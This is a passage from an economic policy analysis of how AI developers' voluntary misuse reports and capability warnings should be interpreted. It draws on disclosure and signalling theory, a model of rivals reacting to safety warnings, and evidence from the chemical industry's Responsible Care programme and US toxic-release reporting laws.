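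Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Regulators and legislators are professionals with staff and may be warier than laboratory subjects, but they rarely get such feedback about misuse. Unlike a buyer, who soon discovers what a seller did not disclose, an official who reads a threat report may never learn which cases the developer left out. A VoxEU column on the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, and policymakers need the same help when they are the audience.

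### Claims that readers cannot check

The disclosure models do not apply to statements that a company could make whether or not they were true. The standard model for these is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 theory of cheap talk. They found that statements that cannot be checked and involve no expense or penalty can still convey some information if the two sides want similar things, but the information becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

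For example, let the severity of misuse be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows it and the regulator does not. The regulator wants rules whose strictness matches the severity, and the developer wants rules that are 0.1 less strict. Suppose the developer can report that misuse is either "minor" or "serious". If it uses "serious" only above some cut-off s, the regulator sets strictness at s/2 after hearing "minor" and at (1 + s)/2 after hearing "serious". At the cut-off, the developer must like both responses equally, so its preferred strictness must lie halfway between them:

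s − 0.1 = (2s + 1)/4, so s = 0.7

The developer therefore calls misuse serious only when its severity is above 0.7, and the regulator sets the strictness of its rules at 0.85 if the developer calls it serious and 0.35 if not. Finer gradations would not help, because the developer would understate severity and the regulator would stop believing it. If the developer wanted rules 0.25 less strict than the regulator prefers, the cut-off would reach 1 and the regulator would learn nothing from the developer's statements.

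Alarming statements are more credible than reassuring ones in this example, but only because the developer wants weaker rules. If it expected strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself, it might exaggerate the threat, giving the regulator reason to doubt alarming statements. A regulator therefore has to know what the company wants before deciding how far to believe it. Anthropic said it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. A company seeking lighter rules would like to say this whatever it had found.

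A company can also try to convince readers by doing something costly. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, talented workers get an education to show employers their talent. The signal works because education is easier for them than for others. Suppose that a reputation for careful monitoring is worth $10 million to any developer. An action proves carefulness if it costs a careful developer less than $10 million and a careless one more. An action that costs both of them $5 million proves nothing, because both will take it.

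Publishing a threat report is probably closer to the second kind of action. It takes investigators and writers, but a developer with poor monitoring can also find a few good cases and write them up well. A developer would send a stronger signal by letting outsiders stage misuse on its models and publish how much of it the developer caught. Such a test would be much more likely to embarrass a careless developer than a careful one.

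Grossman pointed out that signalling models also require buyers to know already how signals relate to quality across many sellers. A regulator has almost no evidence from which to learn this relationship, because only three companies publish threat reports as a series and nobody outside them knows which one monitors best.

Grossman's remedy for claims that buyers cannot check was a warranty. A buyer cannot easily verify how well a car was built, but can see whether it breaks down. If the seller promises to cover the whole loss from a breakdown, the buyer no longer needs to know the car's quality, and will be suspicious of a seller who offers less. A developer could in principle do something similar by accepting liability for harm from misuse that it failed to stop. This would work poorly where victims cannot tell which model an attacker used, because a warranty depends on an outcome that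 both sides can observe.

Visible spending can also reveal information, at least in theory. Bertomeu and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which firms that cannot afford to verify their claims spend an amount equal to their own value on an unverified message, so readers can infer the value from the spending. This leaves the firms with nothing, and the paper questions whether managers would settle on such an arrangement. A developer's spending on its threat-intelligence team could also be informative, but only if outsiders can see it and the company would not have spent the money anyway.

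### One case, several meanings

In these models, everyone agrees on which news is good. That assumption fails for a misuse case, which is evidence about several things at once. It is bad news that someone used the model to do harm, but good news that the company caught them. The case is also evidence of what the model can do. Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign in which Claude chained attack techniques could worry a regulator and impress a customer who wants an agent for complicated work.

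The two hypothetical developers described earlier each detected 100 cases and published 10, but one missed 900 operations and the other missed only 100. Their reports would look alike even if they published everything they knew. Complete unravelling would reveal only the evidence that developers have, which doesn't include a list of the operations they missed.

Under Milgrom's definition of good news, one piece of news is more favourable than another only if every reader would draw a better conclusion from it, whatever they believed beforehand. Neither a report of 20 misuse cases nor a report of 10 is more favourable in this sense. A reader who already knows how good the company's monitoring is will conclude from the report of 20 that there is more misuse, while a reader who already knows how much misuse there is will conclude that the monitoring is better. The rule that a company publishes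 its good news and hides its bad news therefore does not predict which report it would prefer to publish.

In Grossman's model a product can have many characteristics, and unravelling still works because all buyers would pay the same amount for any given combination of them, so the seller faces a single ranking. The same argument would apply to the evidence a developer held if the developer cared only about one regulator and knew how that regulator weighed misuse against detection.

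The result is weaker when a report has several audiences. Suppose a developer publishes one report for regulators, customers and investors, and cares about a weighted sum of their opinions. If everyone knows the weights and the other assumptions hold, unravelling reveals the sum but not necessarily its parts. A developer with better monitoring and a developer with a more impressive model could have the same total and publish equally vague reports. The regulator would then learn each company's total but not which one had the misuse problem.

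The models with disclosure costs fit this setting better, because applying them requires knowing only whether a company gains or loses by publishing. If investors reward evidence of capability, a case that alarms regulators can have a negative disclosure cost, and the developer will publish it willingly. But an outsider who cannot observe the costs can use these models to explain almost any pattern of publication after the fact. A developer can also still claim to have no evidence, and that claim becomes harder to assess, because a developer that reports no cases may have little misuse, weak monitoring or a reason to keep quiet.

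Silence about a figure is most informative when nearly all readers agree on which values are better. Almost everyone, for example, would prefer a company to detect misuse sooner, provided that it did not do so by blocking more legitimate users. Developers can probably calculate the time to detection for cases they have already investigated, so they have less excuse to say they lack evidence, and publishing a typical figure for a whole year would tell attackers little. A regulator can therefore reasonably hold the omission of this figure against a company more than the omission of any particular case. OpenAI and Anthropic both omit it, although the theory predicts that the faster of the two would gain by publishing it. One possible reason is that their readers have not yet penalized the omission.

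## When rivals read the same warning

In the models described so far, a developer's loss from disclosure is a given amount. In practice, part of it depends on how other readers react. A developer that warns the public about a dangerous capability also gives its competitors evidence of its progress, and they may speed up their own research in response.

Anthropic issued such a warning on April 7, 2026. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release but gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also published benchmark results in the same announcement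 and wrote that the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks.

Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed Mythos on a podcast, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. He accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", as reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. This objection could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that a true warning also advertised the product. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a world in which every warning is true and a competitor still treats it as news about the sender's progress.

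### A true warning with two readers

Ding's model has one developer and one rival. The developer tests its AI model and privately learns whether the test produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it is "advanced", meaning it has reached a technical milestone but the rival could still catch up. In Ding's numerical example, 20 percent of tests produce such evidence. Of the developers with this evidence, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those without it.

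A developer with a finding can publish a warning or stay silent, and a developer without one cannot fake it. The warning prompts defenders to act but contains no direct information about progress. The developer's choice depends on three quantities:

- The return, b, is everything the developer gains by warning. It includes a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the developer too, plus any outside reward.
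- The reporting cost covers work such as independent validation and removing sensitive details. It can take any value from 0 to 12 with equal likelihood, and only the developer knows it.
- The loss from pursuit, Ding's word for the rival speeding up, is 3 for an advanced developer, which has a lead to protect, and 1 for any other.

The rival sees only whether the developer has issued a warning. It can then keep to its schedule or accelerate, for example by bringing forward a training run. Accelerating gains it 10 if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise. In either case it also loses 3 by accelerating, or 6 after a warning, because rushing is riskier once the danger is confirmed. After a warning, the rival therefore accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the developer is advanced.

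Suppose b is 4. If the rival never accelerated, advanced developers would warn as readily as others, so 70 percent of warnings would come from them and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, so many advanced developers would stay silent that only 44 percent of warnings would come from them, and the rival would no longer want to accelerate. The rival therefore accelerates after a warning with a probability x that leaves it indifferent between accelerating and not.

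An advanced developer warns if its reporting cost is below b − 3x, and any other developer with a finding warns if its cost is below b − x. The rival is indifferent when 60 percent of warnings come from advanced developers:

0.7(b − 3x) ÷ [0.7(b − 3x) + 0.3(b − x)] = 0.6, so x = b/6.6

When b is 4, pursuit follows 60.61 percent of warnings. Advanced developers report 18.18 percent of their findings, and other developers report 28.28 percent. Given the same evidence of danger, a developer with a reporting cost of 3 would warn if it were not advanced but stay silent if it were.

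To see what this does to safety, Ding assumes that both companies would suffer from the same industry-wide accident. When a developer has a dangerous finding, the chance of an accident is 10 percent. A warning lowers it by 3 percentage points because defenders act, and pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on average only if pursuit follows fewer than 75 percent of them. The results for four values of the return, calculated from Ding's formulas, are as follows:

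| Return to warning (outside reward in brackets) | Findings reported by advanced developers | Findings reported by others | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (0) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 (1.725) | 11.25% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 (3.25) | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 7 (6.25) | 33.33% | 50% | 100% | +0.0767 |

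The changes in risk are small because they are averages over all projects, most of which have no dangerous finding. At a return of 7, pursuit is certain, and public warnings make an accident more likely than if nobody could warn.

Advanced developers send 60 percent of the warnings in the first three rows and 60.87 percent in the last. As the return rises from 0.75 to 7, the rival's reaction goes from rare to certain, but an official who checked only the accuracy of published warnings and how advanced their senders were would notice almost no difference. Ding shows that if the rival's own costs vary, the share of advanced senders rises a little as the return grows, but less than it would if the rival did not adjust.

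### What a voluntary warning implies about risk

In the first row, the developer gets no outside reward. An accident would cost it 25, so reducing the risk by 3 percentage points is worth 0.75. It would accept the reporting cost and the chance that the rival accelerates only if it expected the defenders' work to lower the accident risk by more than pursuit raises it. A regulator can therefore infer from an unrewarded voluntary warning that the developer expects the warning to make an accident less likely.

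An outside reward weakens this inference because the developer may be warning to get the reward. Ding mentions publicity, subsidies and safe harbours, which are legal protections for firms that report a problem under set conditions. When the return is 7, of which outside rewards make up 6.25, developers issue warnings that, on average, increase the risk.

Some reward can still be useful, because a developer does not count the harm an accident would do to everyone else and may warn too rarely without one. In the example, accident risk is lowest with a reward of 1.725. If the developer's own stake in avoiding an accident were large enough, any reward would increase the risk. The inference from an unrewarded warning can also fail if the warning mainly protects the developer's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

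In the model, Altman's objection is a claim about outside rewards. If Mythos Preview's reputation for danger won Anthropic customers, Anthropic's decision to warn is weaker evidence that it expected the warning to reduce risk. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) applies the marketing argument to warnings of human extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) replies that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but a sincere warning can also attract customers.

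Anthropic's conduct supports both readings. It gave up general sales of its most capable model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the defensive work. But credits cost a developer less than their face value, and Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the research preview. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes.) The credits therefore also served as a free trial for some of the world's largest technology companies.

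### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose the return to a public warning is 4 and the developer can instead warn defenders privately, without the rival finding out. Ding assumes that a private report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. The outside reward is the same, so the return to a private report is 3.75.

An advanced developer that reports privately gives up 0.25 and avoids an expected loss of 3x, where x is the chance of pursuit after a public warning. These are equal when x is 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 8.33 percent. If pursuit were more likely than that, every advanced developer would report privately, public warnings would come only from the others, and the rival would stop reacting to them. If pursuit were less likely, all the advanced developers would warn publicly and the rival would always accelerate. The chance of pursuit therefore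 falls from 60.61 to 8.33 percent.

A public warning still implies a 60 percent chance that the sender is advanced, even though some advanced developers now report privately, because the rival is indifferent at that probability. About a third of the advanced developers that report use the private channel. Across both channels, advanced developers report 31.25 percent of their findings, up from 18.18 percent. The others report 32.64 percent, all publicly. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points.

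This improvement depends on a private report earning the same outside reward as a public one, so a private channel helps least when developers warn for publicity. If the reward were publicity, a private report would earn none of it and its return would be only 0.5. By Ding's condition, no developer would then use the channel, and pursuit would stay at 60.61 percent.

### How well the model fits the Mythos case

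Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. The model also leaves out much of what happened in April 2026. In particular, the rival in the model has to guess the developer's progress from the warning, while Anthropic's competitors could read the benchmark results.

The model also assumes that everyone can verify the danger, which was only partly true of Mythos Preview. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld the details from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* and acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify". They published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents about particular flaws. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that nobody has altered it.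 Until then, an outsider cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up over previous frontier models". Some sceptics still thought the warning was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. That comparison helps show how long Anthropic's lead lasted, but reveals little about whether defenders needed the warning in April.

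Pursuit is harder to establish than the danger. On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving security professionals access to less restricted models and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the new model appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos" (Willison, 2026). But OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the programme to February and presents the expansion as preparation for the company's own upcoming models. Giving defenders more access also differs from pursuit in Ding's sense, which is a rush to build more capable systems. To identify pursuit, an outsider would need to compare the rival's actions with its schedule from before the warning, and companies rarely publish such schedules.

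A clearer example of a company reacting to news of a competitor's progress involves no safety warning. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the rumours and the strong performance of a new internal model inspired the company to try all the problems in the set that were still open. Its AI agents solved one about 88 hours after the first agent started work. OpenAI later learned that the rumour concerned an Anthropic employee and a mathematics professor, who had solved a related problem that was not one of the seven. A company can evidently redirect a large effort within days in response to second-hand and partly mistaken news, but this does not establish that a safety warning would have the same effect.

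If there were several rivals, each might also react to what it expected the others to do. Ding does not model this. The direction of the effect also depends on the size of the developer's lead. If a rival had no hope of catching up, news of the developer's progress would discourage it from investing.

### From capability warnings to misuse reports

Threat-intelligence reports mostly concern models that are already on sale. A rival can test those models itself, so it learns less about a competitor's progress from a misuse case than from a warning about an unreleased model. It may still learn what determined users can get a model to do, as it could from Anthropic's November 2025 account of largely autonomous attacks. Developers probably withhold more details from misuse reports to avoid helping attackers than to avoid spurring on rivals.

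Attackers can respond to a report by copying a method or by moving to the AI model whose safeguards failed. Proof of danger makes the rival in Ding's model more cautious about accelerating, but it gives an attacker a reason to try the AI model. Ding's reasoning about withholding still applies if some developers would lose more than others from this response. A developer with weak monitoring would catch fewer imitators and so have more reason to keep a case quiet. Published cases would then come disproportionately from developers with good monitoring, and a regulator who treated those cases as typical would overestimate the industry's safeguards.

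A report that impresses customers benefits the developer even if it doesn't reduce harm, which makes it harder for a regulator to infer risk from the decision to publish. The developer also bears little of the direct harm in many misuse cases. Victims of a romance scam lose their savings, while the developer whose model wrote the messages may lose only some reputation. A regulator therefore has less reason than in Ding's model to assume that a developer published a case because it expected publication to reduce harm. That assumption is safest when the case brings the developer no customers or legal benefit and contains details that defenders can use.

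The developers' private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum is not confidential in Ding's sense, because its members are rivals. A report to a government agency is closer to the confidential channel in Ding's model, provided the agency does not leak it. If developers moved more of their cases into such a channel, their public reports might look much the same. Ding therefore recommends comparing voluntary public warnings with confidential test records that developers must give to an oversight body or outside evaluator.

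## How self-regulation forestalls law, and what it did in chemicals

A developer may also publish threat reports because it expects them to affect legislation. Officials have less reason to pass a law if they believe that companies already have misuse under control. Preemptive self-regulation is voluntary action by firms that makes a law less likely or weaker. Economists have studied it mostly in relation to pollution, and the American chemical industry is one of the best-measured cases.

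### Doing just enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models regulation as the outcome of a contest between firms and citizens. Firms move first and choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, firms lobby against them, and the pressure from both sides determines the legal standard. Firms then produce and sell under whatever standard applies.

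Lobbying is expensive for citizens, who have to learn how pollution affects them, find one another and agree on what to demand. Suppose that a campaign would produce a legal standard of 10 units of pollution control, that each unit is worth 10 to citizens, and that the campaign would cost them 40. If firms do nothing, citizens can gain 100 for 40, so they lobby. If firms voluntarily provide 6 units, a law would add only 4 more. Those are worth 40, which no more than covers the campaign, so nobody lobbies and the standard stays at 6. In general:

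voluntary standard that prevents the law = legal standard − (lobbying cost ÷ value of a unit)

If the campaign would cost 10, firms have to provide 9 units. If it would cost 80, they need to provide only 2, and if it would cost 100 or more, they don't need to provide any.

Citizens get less pollution control than the law would have given them, but in this example they are no worse off. A successful campaign would leave them with 100 − 40 = 60, and the voluntary standard gives them 60 without a campaign. Firms avoid four units of pollution control and save their lobbying expenses.

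Maxwell and colleagues reach a more favourable result. In their model, voluntary cuts change the starting point of the political contest, so a campaign would end in a stricter total standard than if firms had done nothing. If that standard were 11 instead of 10, firms would have to provide 7 units to prevent the campaign, and citizens would get 70. Citizens and firms would then both be better off than under the law that would have passed if firms had done nothing. The model also explains why firms sometimes prefer to fight. If a campaign would cost citizens only 5, firms would have to provide 10.5 units to prevent it, which is more than that law would have required.

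The favourable result depends on one side's lobbying having little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Otherwise a voluntary programme could weaken the citizens' threat. If it helped firms persuade legislators to stop at 8 units, firms would need to provide only 4, and citizens would get 40 instead of 60. The result also does not mean that the standard is high enough. Each citizen hopes that others will pay for the campaign, so the political contest produces less pollution control than is best for society, and a voluntary standard may fall further short.

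Each firm also hopes that others will cut emissions, since one company's cuts help protect the whole industry from regulation. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting firms coordinate their voluntary standards, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage.

For evidence, they studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. They measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of residents who belonged to two large conservation groups. Pollution could itself affect membership, for instance if people who care about the environment move to cleaner states, so they used membership predicted from other facts, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, and their releases fell further over the period.

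This is reasonable evidence that firms cut pollution more where they have more to fear from organised citizens. But conservation groups can also organise boycotts and bring lawsuits, so firms may have feared those rather than new laws. The study did not test whether the cuts prevented any law from passing.

### When the public sees only the firm's report

Citizens in this model can observe what firms do, and firms cannot reverse their cuts later. Officials who read a threat report see only what the developer wrote about its safeguards. In the example, a firm that provides 3 units but convinces citizens that it provides 6 will prevent the law just as effectively as one that does provide 6. Citizens would not know that a law would then be worth 70 to them, far more than the campaign would cost.

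A firm can create such an impression without lying, by publishing many unimportant environmental figures and leaving out the important ones. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) summarises a worldwide study of this practice, known as selective disclosure. The study's results suggest that scrutiny from civil society affects how much companies do it.

Scrutiny can also reduce disclosure. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2006) model a firm that chooses which environmental results to disclose, and an activist group that may audit the firm and punish it for leaving some out. They find that under some conditions the punishment makes the firm disclose less.

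An example simpler than their model shows how this can happen. A firm has two projects, each of which may succeed or fail, and it has a 50 percent chance of learning each result. It can prove any result it knows but cannot prove that it does not know one. The firm's rating is the number of successes the public expects, from 0 to 2. Suppose the firm has learned that one project succeeded and the other failed. If there are audits, publishing the success and hiding the failure carries an expected penalty of 1 point. The table gives the firm's rating, minus any expected penalty, when people believe each project has a 30 percent chance of success and when they believe the chance is 80 percent.

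| What the firm publishes | Poor reputation (30%) | Good reputation (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the success, no audits | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Only the success, with audits | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Nothing, with audits | 0.35 | 1.27 |

Without audits, the firm publishes only the success, whatever its reputation, because readers think it may not know the other result. Audits make a firm with a poor reputation publish both results. They make a firm with a good reputation publish nothing, because the public assumes that it has probably not learned its results and that they are probably good.

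If people knew that this firm had a 90 percent chance of learning each result, saying nothing would earn it less than 1 point, so it would publish both results. This is one reason a policy that encourages firms to track their own environmental effects can work well alongside audits, as Lyon and Maxwell suggest.

An AI developer with a good reputation could respond to criticism in the same way. If journalists attacked it for describing a success and omitting a failure it knew about, it might publish fewer successes and fewer failures.

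### Inviting a law that burdens rivals

Some firms do more than the law requires because they want a stricter law. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, considers a government that would tighten a standard if it knew compliance was cheap. A firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals may adopt a cleaner technology early to show the government that the cost is low.

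Suppose a stricter rule is worth 10 to society, and the government does not know whether it would cost the industry 6 or 15. One firm's share of the cost would be 1 if the total is 6, and 6 if the total is 15. The rule would also win the firm sales worth 4 from a rival with older equipment, so the firm gains 3 if compliance is cheap and loses 2 if it is expensive. Suppose the firm can also adopt the required technology before there is any rule, at an extra cost of 1 in the cheap case and 6 in the expensive one. It will adopt early only if compliance is cheap. The government can infer from early adoption that compliance is cheap and impose the rule, which leaves the firm 2 better off after the extra cost.

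Innes and Sam (2008) list both motives among the possible reasons for voluntary pollution cuts: discouraging environmental groups from lobbying for stricter standards, and encouraging standards that raise rivals' costs. They add that a firm may also hope for fewer inspections. An official can't tell which motive produced a voluntary action from the action alone, but can learn more from what the firm says about a proposed law. A firm that wants to prevent the law will argue that its voluntary efforts make it unnecessary, while one that wants the law will cite those efforts as proof that compliance is affordable.

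Both motives are plausible for AI developers. A company with a large threat-intelligence team might hope that its reports will satisfy legislators. It might also welcome a duty to investigate and report misuse, because smaller competitors would have to build such a team from nothing. The companies' lobbying is therefore useful evidence for interpreting their reports.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

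In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore do little to protect its own reputation.

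The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. The association wanted to improve the public's view of the industry and expected stricter regulation, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Every member had to take part. By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

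Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution prevention and emergency response. The codes specified procedures but not results. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a statement signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

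The programme also required members to make their health, safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

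### What the programme did to pollution

King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. From 1987 to 1996, they followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by toxicity, because a pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another. They based the weights on the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

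Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known companies. In the main analysis, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Toxicity-weighted emissions for the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions even while falling behind other companies.

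King and Lenox were cautious about whether the programme had made its members worse. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. There is stronger evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hardest to reduce and wanted help, and more effective if they were going to improve anyway and joined for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and also question some of the data behind King and Lenox's earlier study. King and Lenox estimated each facility's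 size in past years partly from a figure for yearly changes in production, which companies calculated inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts about a company's other plants to separate the effect of the programme from the reasons for joining it. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. They could estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing plants that were in the programme for such reasons with similar plants outside it.

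Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase cancelled out three to four years of progress. Pollution per unit of activity rose by 15.1 percent.

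The method assumes that pressure on one plant does not directly change pollution at another. If Dow had responded by moving dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look more harmful than it was. The size of the effect also varies with the sample and method. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 percent, and only in some versions of the analysis. But none of these studies found that the programme reduced its members' pollution on average. Perhaps membership protected companies from outside pressure that would otherwise have made them improve.

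Responsible Care did not permanently prevent regulation. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. The programme may have delayed or weakened some of these rules, but nobody can observe the laws that would have passed without it. It may also have made some rules easier to pass, since companies that already follow a practice have less reason to oppose a law requiring it.

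### Accidents and outside certification

The best evidence in the programme's favour concerns accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method to study 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 percent assuming the same underlying accident rate. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

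The same programme could plausibly have reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion damages a company's plant and injures its workers, so the company has good reason to adopt better safety practices when it learns of them. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. An AI developer likewise has a stronger self-interest in stopping attackers from stealing its models than in stopping a romance scam.

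The safety benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that either the programme was effective only in its early years or the rest of the industry had caught up.

The association responded to criticism by adding outside checks. In 1996 it introduced voluntary reviews by other companies in the industry. In 2002 it announced a new management system with mandatory certification by independent auditors, which began in 2005. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also cited a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping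 Responsible Care achieve its promise.

Later studies did not find that certification reduced emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after the change to third-party certification, and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

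One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. A company had to show that it set goals and tracked its progress, but not that it reached any particular level of emissions. Another is that by then the law required most of what the programme had originally asked for. Certifying an AI developer's procedures for finding misuse would share the first problem, since a developer can follow its procedures and still miss most of the misuse.

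### Two legal duties to report

Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a law made members and non-members report the same figures. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which Congress passed after Bhopal, requires manufacturing facilities to report their yearly releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. A facility must report if it has at least ten employees and, in a year, either makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds. A company with several plants that meet these thresholds cannot report only the cleaner ones.

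The first figures, for 1987, came out in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that companies in the Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value that day, and that those with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Over the following years, releases fell by 38 to 51 percent, depending on the class of chemical. Nobody can say exactly how much of this decline the Inventory caused, because there were no comparable figures from before it. In the preemption model, the Inventory made lobbying easier for citizens by giving them information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves, so firms had to do more to prevent a law.

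The Inventory has weaknesses that a similar reporting duty for AI developers would share. Companies supply the figures themselves, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier because they reported more cautiously or accurately. A developer that searches harder for misuse would also look worse. The Inventory also does not record how much each facility produces, so researchers had to look elsewhere for a measure of size to divide the figures by.

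Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, requires a company to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that the provision responded to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers. One example was vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

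Under this duty, the company is the first to judge whether its information is serious enough to report. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) says that some companies weighed evidence of certain serious health effects against all the other evidence about the chemical and wrongly concluded that it did not matter. EPA's position was that companies should consider a significant increase in tumours or birth defects in an animal study for immediate reporting, because the law requires early warning, not proof. EPA also told companies not to dismiss findings about chemicals still in development on the ground that nobody was exposed to them.

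Some companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered a one-time arrangement. A company that registered would audit its files and hand over any study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, it would face no further civil penalty for failing to report those studies on time. EPA warned companies that did not take part that it would actively pursue violations.

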